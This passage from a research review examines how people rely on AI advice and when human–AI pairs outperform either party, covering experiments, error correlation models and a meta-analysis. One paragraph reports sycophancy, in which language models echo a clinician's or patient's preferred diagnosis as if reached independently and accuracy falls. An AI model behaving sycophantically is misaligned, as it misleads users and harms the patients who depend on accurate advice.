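Links to sources were more strongly associated with reliance. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each citation supported the AI's answer. When the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported the AI, and in 2 of 25 if they did not. These judgements were not randomised, so a physician already persuaded by the answer may have read the citation generously. The citations were also useful evidence, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians found support and on 65.8% of the others. A physician who relies on citations will do well on average, but has little protection against a wrong answer that a source only seems to support.

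A few results are more encouraging. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared ways of presenting GPT-4's diagnoses to physicians reading medical images. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy by 7.2% over the bare answer and by 9.7% over a list of possible diagnoses. The accuracy gain alone does not prove that physicians got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but GPT-4 often erred on these cases, so they could benefit from checking its reasoning. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less specifically on wrong answers. Explanations seem most likely to help when a wrong answer comes with a visible mistake in the reasoning.

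### Extra effort and stated confidence

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice. Yan's experiment with trainee teachers is the best evidence that this can help people tell good advice from bad. Answering first helped against misleading advice without a significant loss on good advice. Agudo and colleagues found no significant benefit once participants had seen the AI's verdict. Designers also use "cognitive forcing", adding a step that interrupts quick acceptance. Mishra and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that it reduces over-reliance but demands more effort.

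People may refuse to make the effort to check an AI's answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for questions about research papers that requires readers to engage with the evidence for each claim before accepting a language model's answer. Its designers concluded from feedback that it was too burdensome. They note that people get around a system that requires too much effort, but that a step requiring too little doesn't change their habits.

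Confidence scores take less effort to use, but they help only if they are accurate. In the quiz tournaments, every AI answer came with a confidence score. When the team and the AIs disagreed, choosing the answer with the highest score worked little better than chance, and teams that said they had relied on confidence were right only 52.3% of the time. The systems came from different developers, and a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. Seeing a score may also reassure people regardless of its value, as it did Lai and Tan's participants.

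Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more informative warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating averaged from the ratings of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

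The traffic light varied from case to case, so it could have helped physicians find the errors. But when half of the advice is wrong, being more suspicious of all of it can also raise the overall score. Suppose a physician working alone would be right 70% of the time. If half of the AI's recommendations are wrong, switching from always following them to always ignoring them raises the score from 50% to 70%. If only one in ten is wrong, the same switch lowers the score from 90% to 70%. A warning that raises scores in this kind of trial could therefore make physicians less accurate in a clinic with a better AI.

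### Second opinions

*More Isn't Always Better* tested whether several AIs are safer than one. In its main experiment, 260 online workers in Japan made 50 predictions each about people's incomes, reoffending or dating choices, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right exactly 70% of the time, but the AIs made different mistakes. Participants were more accurate with three AIs than with one in the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but there was no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five AIs did not improve accuracy further.

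Agreement among the AIs mattered more than their number. When three AIs were unanimous, people who had first disagreed were much more likely to switch to their answer, whether it was right or wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* calls this over-reliance, which is a little harsh, because unanimous AIs with different weaknesses are more likely to be right than a divided panel, so it is sensible to give them more weight. But as the table shows, the gap between how often people switched to right and wrong answers widened only for income. For reoffending, people switched to unanimous wrong answers slightly more often than to unanimous right ones, though there were few such cases.

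In panels of five, a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, and people still improved on their first answers. When the panel split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy. Earlier experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite found that a disagreeing second opinion lowers reliance on the first AI whether or not that AI is right. So second opinions mostly change how often people follow advice. They help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice when agreement actually indicates accuracy, and people do not seem to check whether it does.

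### Feedback, money and training

The clearest improvement in discrimination between right and wrong advice comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 online participants. One group earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without incentives or feedback, and also followed slightly more of its right answers.

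The same group received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of them worked. Wrong advice also remained harmful. The group with incentives and feedback solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot, but only 45.5% when it was available and wrong. The other group fell by less, from 42.4% to 30.7%. Participants with incentives and feedback had become better at rejecting bad advice, but they had also become better at the puzzles, so when they did accept bad advice, it was more often on a puzzle they would otherwise have solved.

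Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of money alone. In an experiment with 843 people, some gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received a reminder before every question. Among people with access to the AI, those with money at stake asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. Their accuracy was 16% rather than 11%, and they declined to answer 8% of the time rather than 2%. People with the same stakes but no AI declined 41% of the time. Almost all of the advice was wrong, so following less of it was bound to help, and the experiment cannot show whether money made people better at telling good advice from bad.

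Feedback without extra money may be enough to limit over-reliance in some tasks. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) reports an experiment in which 132 online workers identified everyday objects in distorted images and saw the right answer after each one. Participants came close to the highest score possible from choosing between their own answers and the AI's, and they improved even with an AI that was less accurate than they were. The experiment had no group without feedback, so the result may be due to the task instead. People generally know when they can't make out a picture, but it is much harder to know when they have misunderstood a legal argument or a diagnosis.

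The quiz teams also learned to choose better between their two AIs. When the AIs disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Each game had its own theme, so easier choices in later games may explain part of the rise.

The evidence on training is the weakest. The 44 physicians were still susceptible to planted errors after the 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course reduced their errors.

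### How the assistant's behaviour affects reliance

Few experiments have isolated whether chatbots win too much trust because they sound sure of themselves, though many people suspect this and it is plausible. Shaw and Nave's chatbot stated its wrong answers confidently every time, so they had no hesitant version to compare it with. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause surrender. *More Isn't Always Better* tested a human-like style by rewriting the explanations of three AIs for 88 further participants. People found the advice more useful in some tasks, but on average the style did not affect their performance.

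Other evidence also suggests that people respond to fluent reasons. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations from a language model made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were reading, even though the explanations contained errors. Gor and colleagues found that coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question were good signs that an AI was right, but the quiz teams were more likely to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question. A language model can easily supply both for a wrong answer.

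An assistant can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Gor and colleagues found that quiz teams working with two AIs rarely failed to adopt a right answer overall. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one of the AIs happened to give the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time. The study did not vary this agreement experimentally, and these questions may have been harder, but the difference is very large.

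In the tournaments this agreement was presumably a coincidence, since the AIs were answering the question and not commenting on the team's guess. A chatbot that has read the user's opinion can agree with it much more often. Researchers call the tendency to favour a user's approval over the truth "sycophancy". *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a less obvious form, in which the model's later output includes a diagnosis the clinician mentioned as though the model had reached it independently. In simulated consultations with six language models, diagnostic accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points when the consultation contained biases such as a patient's preference for a wrong diagnosis.

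A doctor who takes such a reply as a second opinion is counting their own opinion twice. The joint output then stays too close to what the doctor already thought, even though the doctor followed the AI's advice. RAIR and RSR can't detect this effect because they count only disagreements. The effect also can't occur in experiments where researchers write the advice in advance, because fixed advice doesn't adapt to what the participant believes.

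### Lay participants, low stakes and planted errors

Many of these experiments deliberately use people without relevant expertise. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, excluded car dealers and professional appraisers. Experts would probably accept wrong advice less often, as the more expert radiologists did in Dratsch and colleagues' study, but they might also reject right advice more often. Macnamara cites research showing that people who know more about a field rely less on algorithms and decision aids.

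The participants also had little at stake. Mishra and colleagues paid a flat £2.50, and the physicians in the randomised trials diagnosed written cases rather than real patients. Small payments made people more careful, so large stakes might make them more careful still. However, Macnamara also cites work in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm, so the laboratory results may either overstate or understate over-reliance in practice.

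The most artificial feature of these experiments is the share of wrong advice. It was almost 100% in the film questions, 50% in the reasoning puzzles and in the flawed arm of the physicians' trial, and 25% for the used cars. In Chanda and colleagues' study, where the errors were the model's own, it was about 12.5%. People who see many errors may become wary, so these experiments may understate how readily people accept a rare one. Stronger models also make fewer of these mistakes. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others.

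An experiment with planted errors measures what happens when the AI is wrong, but judging the overall effect also requires an estimate of how often it is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, access would reduce their scores only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 64% of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious.

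## What complementarity is and when it is possible

In the 100-case example, the joint score of 74 shows augmentation, which means that the person did better with the AI than alone, where they scored 65. It does not show complementarity, because the AI alone scored 75. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) require the joint error to be strictly smaller than both the person's and the AI's, so a tie at 75 would not count.

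Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the person only has to copy its answers. Steyvers and Kumar point out that the person's involvement is then hard to justify, except for legal or ethical reasons. Complementarity is much rarer. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

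In a division of labour, each case goes to either the person or the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this delegation and contrast it with integrating two judgements of the same case. Delegation may only save time, but it can also raise the score. If the person in the example had handled the blurred images and the AI the clear ones, together they would have scored 79, more than either alone. A score above 75 therefore does not prove that anyone combined two judgements. To find out whether they did, a researcher has to look at how the pair worked.

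### Where the room for gain comes from

The pair can improve on the AI's 75 correct answers only in the 25 cases that the AI gets wrong. The person's initial answer was right in 15 of these, so choosing between the two answers can give at most 90 correct, the same as the rational benchmark with perfect foresight.

With the same two scores, the ceiling could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. If the AI were right in all 65 cases the person got right, the person could correct none of its errors and the ceiling would be 75%. If the person were right in all 25 cases the AI got wrong, the ceiling would be 100%. If their errors were unrelated, it would be about 91%. So we can infer little about the room for gain from the two accuracies alone. A person and an AI who are each right 95% of the time but make the same mistakes cannot exceed 95% by choosing between their answers.

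Hemmer and colleagues trace differences in errors to two sources, information and capability. People and AI can each have information that the other lacks, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient or a driving assistant has sensor data. They can also process the same information differently. In an experiment on information, people estimated house prices with help from an AI and saw a photograph that the AI did not have. In an experiment on capability, people classified images with AIs whose strengths differed from theirs to varying degrees. Both kinds of difference increased the room for gain and the gain that people achieved.

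Hemmer and colleagues also split the room for gain into an inherent part, which a pair can reach by picking the right party, and a collaborative part, which requires an answer better than either party's own. In the 100-case example these are 15 and 10 cases. By their accounting, the person made an inherent gain of 9, by keeping nine right answers where the AI was wrong, and a collaborative loss of 10, by rejecting the AI's right answer ten times. The total is −1, the difference between the pair's score of 74 and the AI's 75. The label "collaborative" is misleading here, because the ten losses came from picking the wrong answer, not from a discussion that went badly.

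A pair can sometimes exceed the ceiling of 90 by finding an answer that neither party had. In Hemmer and colleagues' illustration, a radiologist diagnoses a malignant cancer and the AI finds no cancer, but after comparing their evidence they correctly diagnose a benign one. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the same point about any task with several categories. On a yes-or-no question, the pair could do this only by rejecting an answer they had both given, which people rarely do.

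Conversation seems to make new answers more likely. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People beat their unaided performance even on questions that the model could not solve by itself. Some of the new answers may still have been the model's, since a model that fails when asked directly can succeed after a follow-up question. Riedl and Weidmann found no such gains in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where people received fixed advice. People with the AI's advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. Overall, people with advice achieved only 21–38% of the gain available from always choosing the right answer.

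### The choice of comparison

Whether a human-AI pair outperforms the person alone depends on which person it is compared with. Suppose three people score 55, 65 and 75 alone, an AI scores 70, and the three average 72 when they use it. This is complementarity if the comparison is with the AI and the average person, who scores 65. But an employer would get better results by giving every case to the third person, who scores 75 without the AI.

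*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) uses averages of this kind. Over three stock-management problems, people working with a language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the better of the "human-only" and "AI-only" benchmarks, which scored 0.484. This does not rule out that the best participants would have done as well without the model. The "human-only" group also had recommendations from a conventional optimisation method, so the gain is what the language model added to those recommendations.

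The comparison can also be with a group of people. If five people were each right 65% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right 76.5% of the time, more than the AI in the 100-case example. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so a real vote would improve accuracy less. Still, a hospital that could afford either a second doctor or an AI would want to know which helps more, and a comparison with one doctor cannot show that.

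The effect can also depend on which questions are used. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' experiments, treating the questions as a sample from a larger set. The advantage of people with AI over either people or AI alone held up on two tasks that involved judging the sentiment of texts, but not on the law-school admission questions. There, the advantage might have disappeared with different questions from the same test.

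### When a pair can beat both of its members

Campagner and colleagues give exact conditions for a person who never drops an answer that the AI shares. The joint score then differs from each party's own score only through the disagreements:

joint score − AI's score = times the person rightly overruled the AI − times the person wrongly did so

joint score − person's score = times the person rightly gave way − times the person wrongly did so

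In the 100-case example, the first line gives 9 − 10 = −1 and the second gives 15 − 6 = 9. Complementarity requires both to be positive. When the AI is more accurate than the person, only the first needs checking, because if it is positive, the second must be too. The conditions are little more than simple arithmetic, but they show where a pair is failing. In this example, the pair fails in the cases where the person overruled the AI.

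Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven sets of clinicians' diagnoses and found complementarity in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. The researchers call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI weakens people's habit of correcting it. But their counts show that these clinicians fell short of the AI mainly because they rejected good advice. In the knee-scan data, radiologists kept a wrong answer against right advice 238 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 21 times. The other three data sets without complementarity show the same imbalance.

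**Correlated errors and confidence.** In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied how much a statistical model could gain by combining human and machine answers. They had 145 people and five image classifiers sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. The people rated their confidence as low, medium or high and never saw the classifiers' answers. The model used photographs with known answers to estimate how reliable the people and classifiers were and how closely their scores were correlated, then combined their answers to new photographs.

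The correlation between scores was about 0.4 for a person and a classifier, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers. In the model, combining two equally accurate judges multiplies the strength of the evidence by √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. This factor is 1.20 at a correlation of 0.4, 1.08 at 0.7, and 1 at a correlation of 1, where a second judge adds nothing. This is why adding a classifier to a person could help more than adding another person, even when the classifier was less accurate.

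Steyvers and colleagues set a stricter test than usual, requiring the mixed pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. It passed only in the fairly narrow range where the person and the classifier were about equally accurate. On the most distorted photographs, using the confidence of both the person and the classifier raised the mixed pair's accuracy from 63.6% to 72.2%. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models, again learning the correlation from data.

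*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning two parties' probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will do worse than the less accurate party for some human-AI pairs, unless it essentially always follows the same party. One such rule is to follow whichever party is more confident, without learning anything about their errors. The theorem assumes that both parties' probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when one of them gives a probability of 60%, the answer is yes 60% of the time.

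A hypothetical set of 100 cases shows how this can happen:

| Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Cases | Cases where "yes" is right | Right decisions if the more confident party decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 30% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 60% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 40 | 5 | 35 |

Both parties are calibrated, and each alone would be right in 65 cases. When they disagree, the more confident party always says "no", because 30% is further from 50% than 60% is, and that answer is always wrong. The rule is therefore right in 55 cases. Someone who knew that "yes" was right in every disagreement would be right in 75. Complementarity was possible, but achieving it required knowing how the two parties' errors were related. Peng and colleagues do identify one approach with guarantees, in which one party steps in only to correct the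 other's obvious errors.

People often use AI on new kinds of tasks, where nobody knows how accurate it is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers someone who knows only a lower bound on how strongly the AI's forecasts are associated with the truth. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's, or tend to run in the opposite direction, the person can give its forecasts a small weight and be sure of improving on average. If both tend to err in the same direction, the guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person.

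Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.22 for the results of social science experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The second figure may not be typical, because the human forecasts in that data had a mean squared error of 0.51, worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question. Instructing the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to −0.34 and 0.50. Even with the negative correlation, the combined forecast had only 6–7% less squared error than the best forecast based on human forecasts alone.

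### What the AI adds to what the person knows

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, moves from errors to the information behind them. The value of a piece of information, v, is the most that it could reduce the expected loss if someone used it perfectly. The marginal value of the AI's information A, for a person who already has information H, is:

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

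This can be much smaller than v(A), the value of the AI's information on its own. An AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be accurate and still add almost nothing. It can also be much larger. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, too low to justify a risky treatment. If their errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83.1% chance, which is high enough to justify it.

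A person may not use the information perfectly, so Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty:

gain from AI assistance = v(A|H) − loss from combining the evidence badly

If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person would have done better without the AI. Amin and colleagues call this impairment. The equation holds for squared error and some other common ways of scoring predictions, but not for a simple count of right answers.

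### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a doctor who has read a test result may take an AI's recommendation based on that result as independent confirmation.

Suppose someone is estimating the rent of a flat. Similar flats average £1,000 a month, and the only clue, a photograph of the kitchen, suggests £1,300. If the average and the clue are equally reliable, the best estimate is £1,150. An AI that has seen only the same photograph also suggests £1,300. The person treats this as a second clue, averages £1,000, £1,300 and £1,300, and gets £1,200. The AI added no information, but it moved the estimate by £50. Over many flats, counting the same clue twice in this way raises the average squared error by about 11%. If the AI had based its suggestion on a separate, equally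 reliable clue, £1,200 would have been the best estimate, and the average squared error would have fallen by a third.

The general formula uses precision, which is a measure of how much a source reveals (one divided by the variance of its errors). Write τ₀ for the precision of background knowledge, τ_H for the person's evidence and τ_A for the AI's, and let T be their sum. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected squared error of someone who ignores the overlap is:

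1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the error if the sources really were independent, and the second is the error that overlap adds. In the rent example, all three precisions are equal and the overlap is 1. Setting each precision to 1 gives an error of 1/3 + 2/9 = 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the person alone. With the same precisions, the AI would help only if the overlap were below 0.75.

### How overlap changes the effect of a better AI

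Amin and colleagues then let the AI improve while the overlap stays the same. The table shows who does best if the person's evidence and the background knowledge each have a precision of 1.

| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (low) | Never | AI's precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% (middle) | AI's precision below 0.68 | Between 0.68 and 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
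| 85% (high) | AI's precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

With low overlap, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm, because the person double-counts more than they learn. A better AI makes complementarity possible, but only within a narrow range. With high overlap there is no such range, and as the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

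The boundary between low and middle overlap is always 50%. The boundary between middle and high overlap depends on how much the person knows compared with the background, and is 75% here.

A developer could therefore make an AI more accurate without making it more useful as an adviser, if the improvement comes from evidence that its users already have. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss. But their results come from a mathematical model, and they leave measuring overlap in real tasks to future work.

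### Measuring information that people leave unused

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, offer a way to estimate something close to v(A|H) from data. Their agent-complementary information value compares two scores of an ideal decision-maker:

ACIV = best score from the person's decisions plus the new information − best score from the person's decisions alone

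A researcher can calculate how much new information, such as an AI's prediction, could improve people's decisions by training two programs. One predicts the truth from people's decisions alone, and the other from those decisions plus the new information. If the second program supports much better decisions, people were not using information that could have helped them. A small improvement can mean either that they had already used the information or that it was of little use.

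The measure assumes that any information people use will show up in their decisions. It works best when people answer in fine detail. A yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what a doctor noticed, so the measure may count information as unused when the doctor had no way to express it.

Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with one of two AIs. The AIs were about equally accurate, but one had a higher ACIV because it used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. People who used this AI reduced their error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for people who used the other.

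This only weakly supports the measure. The advantage came entirely from people who also saw highlights of the features that supplied new information. Their error fell by 6.94 points with the first AI and 5.31 with the second. Among the rest, the reported averages imply that the AI with the lower ACIV helped slightly more. The experiment suggests that new information helps people when they are shown which features supply it.

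The measure is more convincing when it is used to diagnose what people miss. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment on detecting deepfakes (videos altered by AI). The AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value of all the available information, and unaided people's judgements about 15%. People who had seen the AI's predictions reached only 30%, although they could have reached 65% by copying them. The cue people missed most, a flickering face, was also the one the AI used best. Seeing the AI's predictions helped people only a little with this cue, perhaps because a probability alone does not show them that they should look at the face.

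### Does automation eventually win?

In all three rows of Amin and colleagues' table, the AI alone does best once it is good enough. They conclude that automation is "inevitable" if AI improves but people's use of it does not improve.

The conclusion also depends on the AI having access to enough information. In the model, the AI must become better informed than the person before it does better alone than with the person, but it can draw only on a limited pool of evidence. Suppose a doctor has ten equally useful clues about a patient, most of them from conversation and examination. The AI has access to at most six clues, two of which the doctor already has. However well the AI uses its six clues, it will never do better than the doctor, and the two together will do better than either alone. A new source of data, such as a recording of the consultation, could change this.

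The assumption that overlap stays the same can fail too. As Amin and colleagues acknowledge, people may focus on evidence that the AI doesn't have access to, which would leave less for them to double-count. The model also measures decisions only by their error, leaving out who is responsible for a mistake and what the person's time costs.

If people learned to allow perfectly for the evidence they share with an AI, the AI alone would never do better than a person using it, but the difference might be tiny. With an overlap of 45% and an AI twice as precise as the person, the expected error is 0.333 for the AI alone, 0.363 for a person who double-counts the shared evidence, and 0.331 for a person who combines the evidence perfectly. That last improvement over the AI alone, about half a percent, may not be worth a professional's time. If the AI already had all of the person's evidence, there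 would be no improvement.

Some people seem to learn to combine their own judgement with an AI's, as in Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' experiment with distorted images. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the task. At least 38% of the variation in skill at working with AI could not be predicted from how well people did alone. People whose prompts showed a better grasp of what information the model had got more out of it, though they were no better at solving problems by themselves. People need the same kind of understanding to avoid counting evidence twice. Riedl and Weidmann did not try to teach this understanding, so it remains unknown how far training could delay automation.

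## What experiments have found about complementarity

People working with an AI usually do better than people working alone, but often worse than the AI alone. Most exceptions come from tasks where people were at least as good as the AI, although in a few experiments people also improved on an AI that was better than they were.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, so the data contain 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

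Some experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = (average joint score − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

They also applied a small correction for experiments with few participants. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means an advantage of five percentage points.

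Joint work had a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) compared with the better of the person and the AI, and 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) compared with people alone. On the test just described, joint work would score about two points below the better party and six points above unaided people. The typical experiment therefore showed augmentation without complementarity. The 0.64 is probably a little too high, because the researchers found signs that experiments are more likely to be published when people with AI beat people without it. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better party.

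The average of −0.23 is a poor predictor of any particular experiment's result, because almost 98% of the variation in results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. Explanations and confidence scores, though widely studied, made no significant difference to complementarity.

Which party was stronger mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, joint work beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, joint work did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), though much better than people alone (g = 0.74). The overall average therefore depends on which experiments researchers happened to run. It is roughly what one would expect if the AI was stronger in two-thirds of the comparisons, and it would probably be lower in a collection with better AI systems.

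Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from one project, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AIs. The last column shows the score from picking the right answer whenever the person or the AI had it, assuming that their errors were unrelated.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
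| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The ceiling is about 15 points above the better of the person and the AI in both tasks, but people using the AI scored four points below the AI alone on reviews and nine points above their own unaided score on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason. Unaided people were close to guessing on the reviews, as in Lai and Tan's experiment, and people who are guessing can't tell which of their answers are right.

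The effect also varied by type of task. It was g = −0.27 when people chose between fixed options, as in diagnosing a patient or detecting a deepfake, and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference is statistically significant, but the 0.19 is not significantly different from zero and is based on only 34 effect sizes. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the paper, overstates this evidence when it describes joint work on creative tasks as often better than either party alone.

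Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks suit joint work because they combine human insight with routine filling-in, which AI does well. But the experiments were not randomly assigned to task types, and AI systems in 2020–2023 may have been weaker at writing than at classifying. If so, the apparent effect of task type would partly reflect whether the human or the AI was stronger.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the merits of dividing the work remain almost untested. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of AI's effect on human judgement, points out that most of the systems were classifiers that predate the current generation of language models. The averages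 may therefore not hold for people working with a chatbot today.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the meta-analysis looks pessimistic because most experiments never showed participants which answers were right, and without that people cannot learn when the AI fails. They checked all 74 studies and found that only ten had conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. The typical study was one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

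The table gives their estimates of g compared with the better party, each with a 95% credible interval, a range that probably contains the true value.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

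(The model estimates the differences separately, so they do not exactly match the gaps between the columns.)

Across all studies, the evidence that feedback helps is weak. It is stronger where the AI also explained its answers, and Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the outcome. That would explain why, in many experiments, explanations raised reliance on right and wrong advice alike. But only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. The other 74 came from conditions with feedback but no explanations, where feedback made no detectable difference.

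None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the ten that gave it may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, feedback is easiest to provide when a task has clear answers, and people may find such tasks easier to judge anyway. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one other feature that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the association with feedback was always in the same direction. Any single recorded feature is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a combination of them, or something nobody recorded, still could. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment varied feedback and found a large benefit, although the participants who received feedback were also paid for right answers.

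People can also learn to perform as well as the AI without achieving complementarity. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that people came to follow a better AI more closely when they had informative signals about it. Someone who learns only that the AI is usually right will end up copying it and match its score. To exceed that score, they have to learn which cases the AI gets wrong. In many jobs, the feedback they need would also take a long time to arrive. A radiologist may not find out for months, if at all, whether a patient had cancer.

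### Clinicians with AI

The seven sets of diagnoses that Campagner and colleagues analysed follow the pattern in the meta-analysis closely. The table lists them from the largest advantage for the AI to the largest advantage for the clinicians.

| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% |
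| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Clinicians improved with AI in every row, but they outperformed the AI alone only in the last three, where they had started level with it or ahead. The size of the X-ray gain is doubtful because seven doctors reading 12 images each would make 84 decisions, but the published counts add up to 288. Only the X-ray and colorectal studies used a real AI system, and both found complementarity. That could be a coincidence, but real systems make mistakes that a doctor may recognise, and scripted systems may not make mistakes of that kind.

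Trials with language models have mostly found the AI ahead. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and an hour to work through them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for those who could consult a language model and 74% for those with conventional resources only, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so most of what it could have contributed did not reach the answers of the physicians who could consult it.

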